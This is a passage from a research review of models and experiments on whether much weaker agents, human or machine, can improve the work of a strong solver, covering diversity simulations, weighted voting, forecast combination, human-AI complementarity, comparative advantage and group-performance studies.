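Smoothing makes only a small difference between able and random teams. Reijula and Kuorikoski had already tried a landscape where skill matters more, in *The Diversity-Ability Trade-Off in Scientific Problem Solving* (2021). They added a rising "stairway" of values to the random ring, whose steps only certain jumps can reach. If the steps are 5 and 12 points apart, for example, an agent needs both jumps to climb the stairway.

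When the stairway required three different jumps, able teams generally won. Their lead shrank as teams grew, and with more than ten members the difference was not significant. Random teams had a slight advantage when the team was large and the stairway required many different jumps. A large random team can win because its members have nearly every jump between them, but a small team does better with members who have the right ones.

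In their 2022 paper, Reijula and Kuorikoski also tested an older model by Hong and Page, in which a solution is a string of yes-or-no decisions. Each of an agent's heuristics reverses a particular set of them. Every string has a random value, and an agent keeps a change only if it raises the value. When searches began at random strings, random teams and able teams did equally well.

Reijula and Kuorikoski explain why diversity made no difference. Applying the same heuristic twice restores the original decisions, so an agent with four heuristics can reach at most 16 strings, even if millions exist. A fifth heuristic raises that limit to 32. The best of 32 random values averages 97.0, compared with 94.1 for the best of 16, so the extra heuristic can add only about three points.

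Reijula and Kuorikoski also measured how much each new member added. Hong and Page had proved that a new member can contribute more than the previous one did. In the simulation, this happened 23% of the time in teams of three and 12% of the time in teams of eight. On average, each new member added less than the one before. Reijula and Kuorikoski conclude that investing in individual ability may always be the better option in this model, though they accept that diversity may well beat ability elsewhere.

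### Mixing the best with the rest

A strong solver choosing helpers has no reason to leave itself out, so mixed teams are more relevant here than all-random teams. The online supplement to *Diversity, Ability, and Expertise in Epistemic Communities* tests teams of nine that mix top performers and random agents in different proportions. In relays on landscapes with a smoothing factor above 8, results improved as top performers replaced random agents, until about seven or eight of the nine were top performers. Teams with one or two random members still did better than teams of only top performers.

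In tournaments, every mixed team did better than either kind of pure team at every level of smoothness. The best mix had only three or four top performers. One likely reason is that a tournament keeps only the best result from each round, so a poor suggestion does no harm. In a relay, a member's small improvement can move the team to a point from which the others make less progress.

These results show that a top performer can be less useful to a team than a lower-ranked agent with different jumps. But in each case the random agent replaced another top performer, whose jumps were mostly redundant. It did not have to improve on the work of a single solver far stronger than all the others.

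The supplement also compares these teams with the single best agent. With jumps of up to 12, the single agent did so much worse than every team that its results would have distorted the charts. The one exception to the general pattern was in relays with jumps of up to 24 and a smoothing factor between 20 and 30, where the best agent alone beat a team of nine random agents.

Neither comparison includes a single agent with the same budget as the team. On the original ring, nine agents can have up to twelve different jumps between them, while the single agent has three. A fairer test would let the single agent use the team's extra time to try more jumps. With all twelve, it would match a team that had all twelve between its members on the original ring.

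### What twenty years of models agree on

Landemore and Sakai reviewed this family of models, starting with 2,662 publications that cited Hong and Page's paper or Page's book. After screening these and searching reference lists, they identified ten core studies besides the original. They grouped the simulation results by how predictable the landscape was. A random ring is the least predictable case, because the value of one point can't be used to predict the values of its neighbours.

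| Predictability | Relay | Tournament |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Random teams win | Random teams win |
| Moderate | No difference, or able teams win narrowly | Random teams win narrowly, or results vary |
| High | Able teams win, sometimes narrowly | No difference, or able teams win |

All eight simulation papers, including the original, found that random teams win on unpredictable landscapes. The result failed only in the model with yes-or-no decisions. In one of the papers, Hankins, Muldoon and Schaefer added errors to agents' communication, and random teams still won when predictability was low. Landemore and Sakai conclude that the result is robust when predictability is low and that experts should have a larger role as predictability increases.

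The papers' agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among eight independent papers would be. Four of the eight have overlapping authors, and two more are by Reijula and Kuorikoski. One of the four, *Diversity and Democracy* by Holman, Berger and colleagues, has data and results that overlap with those of Grim and colleagues, according to Landemore and Sakai's own table. The review counts three kinds of landscape as support, but one is the original ring in a new program, and another is the ring with a stairway added. Agreement among such similar models shows that the result doesn't depend on minor details, but it gives little reason to expect the same result from agents with very unequal ability.

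The review also applies its findings to politics. Landemore and Sakai rank areas of US policy by predictability, based on how often newspaper reports use the word "uncertainty". They suggest leaving health care mainly to ordinary citizens and monetary policy to experts. But in these models, a landscape is unpredictable when no skill carries over to the next problem. Health care may be uncertain in many ways, yet doctors and economists still know things that apply from one case to the next.

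Some models of diversity and expertise don't use a ring. Karge models a vote, and Duijf studies small groups that discuss a question with two possible answers. In either setting, nobody can take over a half-finished solution and improve it, so a weak member can help only by making the group more likely to choose the right answer.

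## Theory of combining unequal answers and sharing out work

In a vote, a weak agent contributes only its answer, so the group has to decide how much weight to give it. Statistics has exact rules for weighting both yes-or-no answers and numerical estimates, and these give weak agents very little weight when the gap in ability is large. If the group divides up the work instead, a weak agent can be useful without ever correcting the strong solver.

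### How many weak votes outweigh a strong one

Take a yes-or-no question on which both answers are equally likely beforehand. A strong solver, right with probability *p*, answers yes. A number *n* of weak agents, each right with probability *q*, answer no. If they all err independently, the odds that yes is correct are

*p*/(1 − *p*) × ((1 − *q*)/*q*)ⁿ.

Taking logarithms turns this product into a sum, so the best rule is a weighted vote in which an agent's weight is log(*p*/(1 − *p*)), the logarithm of its odds of being right. Nitzan and Paroush published this result in *Optimal Decision Rules in Uncertain Dichotomous Choice Situations* (1982). Shapley and Grofman (1984), in *Optimizing group judgmental accuracy in the presence of interdependencies*, give the same rule and point out that an agent's weight depends only on its own accuracy. An agent that is right half the time has zero weight,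 and one that is right less often has a negative weight, because the opposite of its answer is the better guess.

A solver that is right 99% of the time has a weight of 4.60 in natural logarithms, and an agent that is right 60% of the time has a weight of 0.41. Eleven such agents have a combined weight of 4.46 and twelve have 4.87, so at least twelve must unanimously oppose the solver to overrule it. The table gives the number needed for other accuracies.

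| Strong solver's accuracy | Opponents right 55% of the time | 60% | 70% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 11 | 6 | 3 | 2 |
| 95% | 15 | 8 | 4 | 3 |
| 99% | 23 | 12 | 6 | 4 |
| 99.9% | 35 | 18 | 9 | 5 |

With one solver and twelve helpers, the helpers all oppose the solver on about one question in 26,000, and even then they are right only 57% of the time. Following them in those cases raises the group's accuracy from 99% to 99.0005%. A hundred independent helpers would raise it to 99.7%.

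Weak voters are more useful when there are two strong voters. Shapley and Grofman's example is a group with two members who are right 90% of the time and three who are right 60% of the time. A simple majority is right 87.7% of the time, which is worse than either strong member alone, but the weighted vote is right 92.7% of the time. Under the weighted vote, the two strong members decide when they agree, and the other three break the tie when they don't. With only one strong member, there is no tie to break, and the three weak members can never outvote the strong one under this weighting.

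The rule also requires knowing how accurate everyone is. Berend and Sapir call this a very restrictive assumption in *Range of asymptotic behaviour of the optimality probability*. If the group believes its helpers are right 60% of the time when the true figure is 55%, it will overrule the 99% solver whenever twelve helpers oppose it, and nine out of ten of those decisions will be wrong.

Weak agents can help more on questions with many possible answers, because their wrong answers are less likely to match. Suppose there are 100 wrong answers, and an agent that errs is equally likely to give any of them. If three agents who are each right 20% of the time independently give the same answer, and a solver who is right 95% of the time gives a different one, the three are right about eight times out of nine. Adding twenty such agents to the solver would raise accuracy from 95% to more than 98%.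 But real mistakes are seldom so scattered. If most agents who go wrong make the same mistake, their agreement may only mean that they all made it.

### Averaging numerical estimates

For numerical estimates, the usual way to combine answers is to average them. The best-known result here is the Diversity Prediction Theorem, which Page has done much to popularise:

crowd's squared error = average squared error − diversity.

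The crowd's estimate is the plain average, and diversity is the average squared distance of the members' estimates from the crowd's. Romaniega proves the theorem in a few lines as a case of Pythagoras' theorem. Since diversity can't be negative, the crowd is never worse than its average member. This is only weak synergy, because the theorem doesn't compare the crowd with its best member.

For example, suppose the true value is 100, the strong solver says 101 and the weak agent says 110. Their squared errors are 1 and 100, which average 50.5. The crowd's estimate is 105.5, the diversity is 20.25, and the crowd's squared error is 50.5 − 20.25 = 30.25. This is well below the average member's squared error but about 30 times the strong solver's. If the weak agent had said 90 instead, the crowd's squared error would still have been 20.25.

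The theorem does not imply that more diversity means less error, because changing anyone's estimate usually changes both terms on the right. In one of Romaniega's two-person examples, diversity rises from 0.04 to 0.14 and the crowd's squared error rises more than fortyfold. He criticises a lecture in which Page said that a crowd must lack diversity to be badly wrong, though he acknowledges that Page has been clear on this point elsewhere.

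### The best weights for two estimates

A plain average is a poor choice when the members are very unequal. The economists Bates and Granger worked out the best weights in 1969, and recent work such as *Corrected Forecast Combinations* (2026) still builds on their formula. It assumes that neither estimate is systematically too high or too low. Let *s* be the typical size (standard deviation) of the strong solver's errors, *t* that of the weak agent's, and *ρ* the correlation between them. The best weight for the weak estimate is

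*w* = (*s*² − *ρst*) / (*s*² + *t*² − 2*ρst*),

and the strong estimate gets the rest. The variance of the combined error, which is its average squared size, is then *s*²*t*²(1 − *ρ*²) / (*s*² + *t*² − 2*ρst*).

Suppose the strong solver's errors have a spread of 1 and the weak agent's errors have a spread of 10. The strong solver alone has an error variance of 1.

| Error correlation | Best weight for the weak estimate | Variance with the best weight | Variance if the group assumes no correlation |
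|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.010 | 0.990 | 0.990 |
| 0.1 | 0 | 1.000 | 1.010 |
| 0.3 | −0.021 | 0.958 | 1.049 |
| 0.5 | −0.044 | 0.824 | 1.088 |
| 0.8 | −0.082 | 0.424 | 1.147 |

The weak estimate cuts the variance by about 1% with no correlation and adds nothing at a correlation of 0.1. In general, it adds nothing when the correlation equals *s*/*t*, which shrinks as the gap in ability grows.

Beyond that point, the weak estimate becomes useful again, but with a negative weight, because the weak agent tends to exaggerate errors that the strong solver also makes. If the weak estimate is well above the strong one, the strong one is probably a little too high as well, and the group should lower it slightly. At a correlation of 0.8, this correction would remove more than half of the variance.

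In practice, groups rarely know the correlation well enough to do this. *Forecast combinations* (2022), a review of more than 50 years of research, explains that estimates of the "optimal" weights tend to contain large errors because correlations are hard to measure. It reports that methods which ignore correlations have often worked better than those that try to use them, and Bates and Granger themselves suggested ignoring them. That may be sensible for forecasts of similar quality, but with spreads of 1 and 10, ignoring a correlation of even 0.1 makes the group slightly worse than the strong solver alone (last column of the table). A group without good evidence about the correlation should probably leave out the weak estimate.

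Adding more weak agents helps only if they are fairly independent. Suppose each weak estimate has a spread of 10 and the strong solver's estimate has a spread of 1. The average of a hundred independent weak estimates also has a spread of 1, so combining it with the strong solver's estimate halves the variance. According to *Why Are Experts Correlated?*, *J* judges with correlation *ρ* are equivalent to *J*/(1 + (*J* − 1)*ρ*) independent ones. At a correlation of 0.1, a hundred judges are equivalent to about nine independent ones, and no number of judges is equivalent to more than ten. The hundred weak estimates would then cut the strong solver's variance by about 8% instead of 50%.

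### When a person and a machine complement each other

*Bayesian modeling of human–AI complementarity* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2022) applies similar reasoning to people and AI systems that classify images. It defines complementarity as a person and a machine together doing better than either two people or two machines. This is stricter than synergy because the stronger party must do better with the weaker party than with another of its own kind. In that respect it resembles the equal-budget baseline.

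In their model, a classifier gives every category a score, and its strength is how far the right category's score tends to exceed the others, relative to the noise in the scores. Suppose the machine is clearly stronger. Let *k* be the person's strength divided by the machine's, *ρ* the correlation between the person's scores and the machine's, and *ρ*′ the correlation between two machines. The condition for complementarity is then

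(1 + *k*² − 2*ρk*) / (1 − *ρ*²) > 2 / (1 + *ρ*′).

The left side is the squared strength of the person and machine together, and the right side is that of two machines, both relative to one machine alone. In an image experiment, Steyvers and colleagues estimated correlations of about 0.33 between people and machines and 0.71 between different machines. With those values, *k* must be above 0.72. If the machine is right 95% of the time with 16 categories, the person must be right roughly 77% of the time. Steyvers and colleagues describe the range of differences that allows complementarity as "relatively narrow". If the person's scores were uncorrelated with the machine's, accuracy of roughly 41% would be enough, but 20% would still fall short.

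A person who fails this test can still add something. The left side of the condition is greater than 1 unless *k* equals *ρ* exactly, so in theory even a very weak partner almost always improves on a single machine. This is the Bates and Granger result again, including the possibility that a weak partner's answers should get negative weight. But the improvement is small. A person who was right 20% of the time, with uncorrelated scores, would raise the machine's 95% to just under 96%, while a second machine would raise it to about 97%. A person like this is worth consulting only if a second machine is unavailable or costs more.

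### No free lunch

The rules so far require knowing either that errors are independent or exactly how they are correlated. Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2024) prove in *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration* that having every agent report honestly how sure it is does not remove this requirement. They consider yes-or-no questions and agents who are *calibrated*, meaning that when an agent gives a 70% chance of yes, the answer is yes in 70% of such cases. A fixed rule turns the agents' probabilities into a single answer. According to the theorem, any rule that doesn't essentially always defer to the same agent will, in some situations, do worse than the least accurate agent.

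A small example shows how this can happen. Two advisers judge the same 100 cases:

| Number of cases | First adviser's chance of yes | Second adviser's chance of yes | Right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | 90% | 90% | Yes in all 45 |
| 45 | 20% | 20% | No in 35, yes in 10 |
| 5 | 90% | 20% | No in all 5 |
| 5 | 20% | 90% | No in all 5 |

Both advisers are perfectly calibrated, and each is right in 85 cases. Following whichever is more confident gets only 80 cases right, because when they disagree, the more confident adviser says 90% and is always wrong. Averaging the two probabilities also gets 80 right, because it gives that adviser's answer 55% in those cases. An adviser's 90% is accurate over all the cases in which it says 90%, but not over the ones in which the other adviser disagrees.

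The theorem has one exception, which is that it is safe to follow an agent that is completely certain and whose certainty is always justified, whatever the others think. Peng and colleagues suggest that one party could therefore make the decisions while the other steps in only to correct obvious mistakes. Correcting mistakes is a plausible job for a weak agent, since checking an answer is often easier than finding one. But being 95% sure is not enough to guarantee a benefit, and a weak agent that is often certain and sometimes wrong would not be calibrated, so the guarantee would not apply to it.

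The other solution is to keep records of the advisers' earlier cases. These would show that the answer is always no when the advisers disagree, and a rule based on this gets 90 cases right. Peng and colleagues argue that successful methods of combining predictions rely either on this kind of learning or on independence. They think human-AI trials have had disappointing results partly because they usually have neither.

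The theorem is a worst-case result, so it shows that bad situations exist for every rule, but not that they are common. It also applies only to rules based solely on the probabilities. A weak agent that can point to a specific error that the others can check gives the group information the theorem doesn't cover.

Some of the harm also comes from how people use advice. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* divides the effect of AI advice into the information it adds to what the person already knows and the distortion that results when the person uses it badly. If the person and the AI know mostly the same things, the advice adds little information to make up for the distortion.

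### Voters who depend on one another

Dependence between voters can help as well as harm. Shapley and Grofman imagine three voters, one of whom is certain to be wrong, though nobody knows which. The other two are each right 90% of the time. Any given voter is then right 60% of the time, but the majority is right 81% of the time, compared with 64.8% for three independent voters of the same ability. This is because the voters' errors rarely coincide. A unanimous vote is always wrong, so the group would be right 82% of the time if it did the opposite whenever all three agreed.

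More often, voters make the same errors. Shapley and Grofman suggest treating voters who tend to agree as a bloc with a single weight. In the extreme case, twelve helpers who always give the same answer count as one helper and should never overrule a solver who is right 99% of the time.

Karge models shared errors through an *opinion leader*, an outside influence whom each voter follows with some probability *π* instead of voting independently. A group is more diverse if *π* is lower. It is more able if its members have a larger margin Δ*p*, the amount by which their average chance of choosing the right option exceeds that of choosing any wrong one. Suppose one group has a margin that is larger by *λ*, and the other follows the leader less often by *ε*. By Karge's threshold, the more diverse group has the better guarantee when

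*ε* ≥ *λ*(1 − *π*) / (1 + Δ*p*).

With a margin of 0.5 and a *π* of 0.2, raising the margin to 0.6 helps about as much as lowering *π* to 0.147. The threshold balances only the part of the guarantee that covers a mistaken leader, which is by far the larger part in this example. The guarantees are also worst-case minimums for two groups of equal size, so they don't show when either group would beat its best member.

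The model is still useful for a group with one strong solver. Karge's guarantee approaches certainty as the group grows only if *π* is below Δ*p*/(1 + Δ*p*). For helpers who are right 60% of the time on a yes-or-no question, the margin Δ*p* is 0.2, so the limit on *π* is one in six. If they follow someone else's lead more often than that, having many helpers may not protect the group when the leader is wrong.

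In such a group, the leader is likely to be the strong solver. If helpers sometimes copy its answer, their agreement is weaker evidence that the answer is right, because some of them are only repeating it. Their disagreement is as informative as before, since a helper who disagrees can't have copied, but it becomes much rarer. If each of the twelve helpers copies the solver half the time, the chance that all twelve disagree with it falls by a factor of about 4,000.

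Duijf's *Diversity and expertise in binary classification problems* simulates teams of nine agents whose answers are correlated when they share sources of information. Each agent consults five of 13 or 17 sources, some more reliable than others, and goes with the majority of them. Expert teams consist of the best agents, who nearly all consult the same few reliable sources and so rarely disagree. Members of diverse teams share as few sources as possible. When teams decide by vote, the diverse teams do better as long as their members are individually less than about eight percentage points worse than the experts. The expert teams do better when the gap is larger.

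An eight-point gap is small compared with the gap between 95 and 20. The expert teams also gained little from teamwork, scoring at most 1.7 points more than their best member. Whenever an expert team beat the diverse teams, its best member alone also beat them. Duijf expected diverse teams to do better when members shared their evidence instead of just their opinions, but the same side won in every setting except one.

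Duijf's agents give equal weight to every piece of evidence, however unreliable its source, which puts diverse teams at a disadvantage. With log-odds weights, an extra independent source could never make the team worse, because a source at chance level would have no weight. His results therefore apply to groups that can't tell good evidence from bad. He also didn't test a team of the best agent and several others with different sources, which would be closer to a strong solver with helpers.

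### Dividing the work

All of these rules apply when everyone answers the same question. If the group divides up the work, an agent that is worse at every task can still help by freeing the strong solver's time. This is the principle of *comparative advantage*, which the economist David Ricardo used in 1817 to explain why a country gains from trade even with a country that produces everything less efficiently.

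Suppose a project consists of cleaning a data set and then analysing it. The strong solver needs 15 minutes for the cleaning and an hour for the analysis. The weak agent needs an hour for the cleaning and 100 hours for the analysis. In a ten-hour day, the strong solver alone completes eight projects. If the weak agent does all the cleaning, the strong solver can spend the day on analysis, and together they complete ten. The weak agent is four times slower at cleaning and 100 times slower at analysis, so its comparative advantage is in cleaning.

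As in the earlier example of 200 waiting problems, the gain exists only because the strong solver is short of time. If it has to redo half of the data sets, the weak agent saves it only half as much time, minus the time spent finding the bad ones.

### The cost of explaining

Handing over work takes time too. If the strong solver spends five minutes per project explaining what to do and checking the result, the pair completes about 9.2 projects a day instead of ten. If it spends 15 minutes, the gain disappears, because the strong solver could have cleaned the data itself in that time. Handing over a task therefore helps only if it takes the strong solver less time than doing the task itself.

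The AI researcher Katja Grace argues in *We Don't Trade with Ants* (2023) that people don't trade with ants mainly because the two can't communicate. Ants could do many useful things for people, she says, such as cleaning places that people can't reach or chasing away other insects. She thinks humans and an advanced AI could communicate, so she rejects the argument that the AI would have no more reason to trade with humans than humans have to trade with ants.

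This is a good objection to the idea that a large gap in ability by itself rules out useful work. But even when the two can communicate, doing so may take too much of the solver's time. Suppose the strong solver in the example becomes 100 times faster at both tasks, while the weak agent stays the same. Cleaning the data now takes the solver nine seconds. Few tasks can be explained to a person and checked in less than nine seconds of the solver's time. Even if explaining and checking took no time, the solver alone would complete 800 projects a day, and the weak agent's ten clean data sets would raise that to 802. The gain is still two projects a day, but that is now 0.25% of the solver's output instead of 25%.

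Grace's ant example suggests that the gain might last longer when a weak agent has access or knowledge that the strong solver can't get. An ant is useful in a narrow pipe because a person can't fit inside. Likewise, a weak agent with such access or knowledge saves the strong solver more than a few seconds.

### Cheap copies of the strong solver

The operator of an AI system can often run another copy of it, whereas a busy surgeon can't hire a second copy of herself to do her paperwork. Comparative advantage still applies when copies are available, but the price of a copy limits what a weaker agent's help is worth. Suppose the strong solver costs $4 an hour, and the weak agent takes an hour to clean a dataset that a copy of the solver could clean in 15 minutes for $1. The weak agent's hour is then worth at most $1, however many projects are waiting. If the solver becomes 100 times faster at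 the same hourly price, the limit falls to one cent.

The economist Pascual Restrepo reaches a similar conclusion for a whole economy in *We Won't Be Missed* (2025). He assumes that artificial general intelligence makes it possible to do all economically valuable work with computing power. He distinguishes *bottleneck* work, which is essential to growth, from *supplementary* work, which isn't. As computing power expands, all the bottleneck work is automated, though people may still do some supplementary work. Wages approach the value of the computing power needed to do the same work, and labour's share of total income approaches zero.

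People may therefore still have jobs in Restrepo's model, as comparative advantage implies, but their contribution shrinks toward zero as a share of the total. This result describes the long run, after computing power has grown enormously. While computing power is scarce, a copy of the strong solver is expensive, so the limit on the value of help is higher. The model also assumes that machines can do every valuable task, so it can't be used to tell whether people will keep some knowledge or access that machines lack.

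## Experiments with groups of people of unequal skill

Real groups seldom know the figures they would need to weight answers of unequal quality well, and politeness would keep some groups from using those figures even if they had them. Psychologists test how well groups perform by comparing their results with those of their best member, or with the best result from the same number of people working alone.

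Most groups do not outscore their best member. *When None of Us Perform Better than All of Us Together* reports an experiment with 79 groups of about four people, in which groups outscored their average member by 9.8 points but their best member by only 0.01. The higher the best member's score, the less the group tended to gain over it (a correlation of −0.4). Strong members might benefit least from a group, but luck would produce some of the same pattern, since a member who scores unusually well by chance is hard to beat.

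### Puzzles with a provable answer

The clearest exceptions come from a code-breaking puzzle that the psychologist Patrick Laughlin and his colleagues gave to individuals and to groups of two to five. The letters A to J stand for the digits 0 to 9 in an unknown order. On each turn, the solver proposes a sum such as A + B, gets the answer in letters, then guesses at the code and learns whether the guess is right. If A + B = DG, then D must be 1, because two different digits add up to at most 17. Longer sums can reveal more. Adding all ten letters gives 45, so the answer shows in one turn which letters stand for 4 and 5.

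According to *Groups perform better than the best individuals on letters-to-numbers problems* (2006), groups of three, four and five needed fewer turns and proposed more complex sums than the best of an equal number of people working alone. Pairs needed more turns than the larger groups, but groups of five did no better than groups of three. In *When Three Heads Are Better Than Two* (2006), Wiley and Jensen studied how group size and differences in mathematical skill affect work on similar puzzles. Their groups of three also beat the best individuals.

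This is strong synergy, though the score counts turns rather than time. A group could talk as long as it liked between turns without penalty, and it had several people's thinking to draw on. The experiment doesn't show how well the best individual would have done with that much extra thinking time.

Groups probably do well on this puzzle because a member with a good idea can prove that it is good. For example, anyone can check that the ten digits add up to 45. Psychologists call this property *demonstrability*. *Group Problem Solving*, a set of University of Oregon lecture notes, gives two rules of thumb for tasks with a correct answer. On puzzles where the answer is obvious once seen, "truth wins", meaning that one member with the right answer is enough. On most other tasks, the group adopts the right answer only if at least two members have it.

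The difference between these rules is large when skills are very unequal. Suppose a strong solver is right 95% of the time and two helpers are each right 20% of the time, independently. The group is right 96.8% of the time if one correct member is enough, but only 34.4% of the time if it takes two, because both helpers are usually wrong. A real group would presumably learn to trust the strong solver, but only after noticing its record.

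### Knowing who the expert is

Bonner's dissertation, *Expertise in Group Problem-Solving* (2000), lists demonstrability among three features that a task should have if members are to recognise who is good at it. This recognition seems to help. *Is Your Team Using Its Biggest Resource?* (Baumann and Bonner, 2013) reports that groups whose members all know who is expert at what discuss information more thoroughly, weigh it more appropriately, and generally perform better than groups without this knowledge.

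A group that always follows its expert can only match the expert, so recognising expertise mainly prevents losses. To do better than the expert, the group must also notice when someone else is right.

Groups can do worse when they know who is best but someone else makes the decisions. In the experiments in *When Power and Expertise Collide, How Do Groups Decide?* (2024), groups did worse when they received feedback on everyone's performance and then saw the worst performer put in charge. Giving the worst performer the final say did not by itself cause the harm. In two further studies, people who knew of such a mismatch thought the arrangement less fair and expected less success.

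### Two observers and a faint signal

The most precise evidence on unequal partners comes from a test of eyesight. In *Optimally interacting minds* (2010), Bahrami, Olsen and colleagues showed pairs of people two brief displays, each with six striped patches. In one display, one patch had slightly higher contrast than the rest, and each person privately chose the display that contained it. If the two disagreed, they talked until they reached a joint decision.

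An observer's *sensitivity* measures how reliably they detect small differences in contrast. Bahrami and colleagues compared the pairs' sensitivity with four models of what partners might tell each other:

- They share only their choices and settle disagreements as if by coin toss. The pair's sensitivity is then the average of the two members'.
- They learn from feedback who is better and follow that person, so the pair matches its better member.
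- They share how confident they are on each trial.
- They share what they saw and, separately, how reliable their eyesight is, which allows the best possible weighting.

The confidence-sharing model fitted the results best. It assumes that each observer sees the true difference in contrast, *c*, plus a random error with a spread of *σ*. Sensitivity *s* is 1/*σ*, leaving out a constant that cancels. An observer's confidence is the difference they saw divided by *σ*, with a plus sign for one display and a minus sign for the other. The pair adds the two confidences and chooses the display that matches the sign of the total.

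On average, the total is *c* × (*s*₁ + *s*₂). Dividing by *σ* gives each person's confidence a random error with a spread of 1, so the total of two independent confidences has a spread of √2. The pair's sensitivity is therefore

(*s*₁ + *s*₂) / √2.

If *s*₁ belongs to the better observer, the pair beats that observer only when *s*₁ + *s*₂ is greater than √2 × *s*₁, which means that

*s*₂ > (√2 − 1) × *s*₁ ≈ 0.414 × *s*₁.

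If the weaker partner has less than about 41% of the stronger one's sensitivity, the pair does worse than the stronger partner alone, even if both report their confidence accurately. This happens because the pair gives both partners' confidence equal weight, although the weaker partner's contains as much random error and less information. With the best weighting, which would also take each person's reliability into account, the pair would never do worse than the stronger partner alone.

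| Weaker partner's sensitivity (stronger partner = 1) | Pair using coin tosses | Pair sharing confidence | Pair with the best weighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.41 | 1.41 |
| 0.7 | 0.85 | 1.20 | 1.22 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 1.06 | 1.12 |
| 0.2 | 0.60 | 0.85 | 1.02 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.71 | 1.00 |

If the stronger observer is right 95% of the time, the weaker one must be right about 75% of the time for the pair to do better than the stronger observer alone. Guessing would give 50%. A partner who is right 60% of the time would lower the pair's accuracy to 91%.

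In the first experiment, the weaker member of each of the 15 pairs had more than half the sensitivity of the stronger one, and the pairs beat their better members. To create wider gaps, Bahrami and colleagues secretly added visual noise to one or both screens on randomly chosen trials. When only one partner had noise, pairs no longer reliably beat the better member, and most of those with a ratio of weaker to stronger sensitivity below 0.4 did worse than the better member. A straight line fitted to all the results puts the break-even ratio at about 0.43, close to the predicted 0.41.

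Two more experiments separated the effects of discussion and feedback. Pairs who learned the right answer after each trial but couldn't discuss their choices did no better than their better member. When pairs could talk but never learned the right answer, they still beat their better member.

*Haptic communication optimises joint decisions and affords implicit confidence sharing* (2019) repeated the test without conversation. When partners disagreed, they moved a shared cursor, and each could feel how hard the other was pushing. Pairs with a ratio above 0.4 again beat their better member and decided much faster than pairs who talk.

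### Equal weight for unequal partners

In the noise experiment, nobody could tell whose screen was noisy on a given trial, so the pairs could not know whom to discount. Bahrami, Olsen and colleagues (2012), in *What failure in collective decision-making tells us about metacognition*, made it possible to learn this by always giving the noise to the partner who had done worse in a preliminary test and showing both partners, after every trial, who had been right. The 15 pairs who talked still did significantly worse than their better member.

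Another 15 pairs, with the same kind of handicap, did not talk but showed each other their confidence by moving a marker up to five steps along a line. These pairs did at least as well as their better member, and significantly better relative to that member than the pairs who talked. Conversation therefore seems to have caused part of the loss. But when both partners had clear screens, talking alone worked best, and pairs who also used the marker gained less.

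In other experiments, in Denmark, Iran and China, partners gave each other's opinions nearly equal weight however much their competence differed, even when they received explicit feedback on the difference or earned money for joint accuracy. *Making better decisions in groups* calls this *equality bias* and suggests that people may be trying to avoid conflict or share responsibility for a difficult decision. Members of small groups also tend to match each other's expressed confidence, which makes it harder to tell who is more competent. Teams of language models make similar compromises with their less expert members.

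Equality bias does little harm when partners are equally skilled, but it does serious harm when a strong solver has much weaker partners. The pair always had the better observer's answer available, so the harm came from choosing poorly between answers rather than from a lack of ideas.

### Speed and quality on harder tasks

People can divide little of the work of answering a yes-or-no question, but Almaatouq, Alsobay and colleagues (2021), in *Task complexity moderates group synergy*, used a task that people can divide. Participants assigned students to rooms, trying to give the students rooms they valued while following rules about who could live near whom. A simple version had six students, four rooms and two rules, and a complex one had 18 students, eight rooms and 18 rules.

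After 1,200 people had worked alone on several of these tasks, 196 groups of three and 234 individuals worked on five new ones. Group members could send each other text messages and move different students at the same time. As a benchmark, Almaatouq and colleagues drew three individuals of comparable skill at random and picked the one who had done best in the first round, as a manager might choose someone on past results.

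The groups scored higher than a randomly chosen individual but slightly lower than the highest scorer, by about 0.08 standard deviations. They did much better on speed as the tasks grew harder, and finished the most complex task as fast as the fastest individual. Almaatouq and colleagues also measured efficiency, the score divided by the time taken. Groups were more efficient than the most efficient individual on the most complex task, but less efficient on simple tasks.

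These are clock times, so a group of three would have to finish in a third of the time one person takes to use the same amount of labour. Groups may still be worthwhile when a deadline is close, but the experiment provides no reason to expect that a strong solver would get a better answer from working in one.

The records of every move help explain why. Groups tried more assignments, and more varied ones, than individuals did, but the best assignment they found was no better than the highest scorer's best. They also failed to submit their own best assignment about 14% of the time, compared with 6% for the highest scorer. Almaatouq and colleagues suggest saving the best solution so far and appointing a leader who can decide when to stop. Saving the best solution would directly address the failure to submit it.

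A smaller study with the same kind of task found that complexity had the opposite effect. In *Better together?*, Nederhand, Kervers and colleagues (2026) had 85 participants work alone or in groups of three over video calls. On simple tasks, groups scored 100% of the maximum and individuals 94%. On harder ones, groups scored 90% and individuals again 94%, a difference that was not quite statistically significant.

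This is weak evidence against the earlier result. Each group condition had 21 people and so only seven groups, and the analysis counted each member as a separate observation even though the three members of a group shared one score. The harder tasks, with eight students, six rooms and eight rules, were far simpler than the hardest ones in the 2021 experiment. Nederhand and colleagues also compared groups with average individuals rather than with the best of three, who would probably also have come close to the maximum on the simple tasks. They explain their result by noting that one member had to share a screen for the whole group, which may have encouraged the others to contribute less.

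### Outsiders in innovation contests

Contests avoid the problems of conversation because the solvers never meet. *Marginality and Problem Solving Effectiveness in Broadcast Search* (Jeppesen and Lakhani, 2009) analysed 166 scientific problems from the laboratories of 26 firms. The firms' own scientists had already failed to solve most of them. InnoCentive, a company that runs prize contests, sent the problems to a network that grew to 80,000 people, and outsiders solved 49.

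Jeppesen and Lakhani asked solvers how far each problem was from their own field, on a scale from 1 (inside it) to 7 (outside it). Among the 320 who gave complete answers, including 39 winners, each extra point raised the odds of winning by 3.3%. The finding is fragile, because it was only just significant and lost significance when they excluded solvers who had worked in teams. The average distance was 2.9, so most of these people were working fairly close to their own fields.

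In one contest, a laboratory could not work out what a pathology meant for the safety of its research programme, even after consulting specialists. A scientist with a doctorate in protein crystallography, the study of the structure of proteins, solved the problem with methods common in her field. She may well have been a weak agent if ability means average performance on toxicology problems, but she was an expert in the one method that this problem required.

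The winners look much more like specialists from other fields than like people with little skill. Of the solvers who answered the survey, 65% had doctorates and another 19% had other advanced degrees. Solvers with fewer scientific interests were somewhat more likely to win, which suggests that specialists had an advantage over generalists. Nearly three-quarters of winners built at least partly on solutions that they or others had already developed. Women who entered won more often than men, which Jeppesen and Lakhani suggest may be because the women who chose to enter were especially able.

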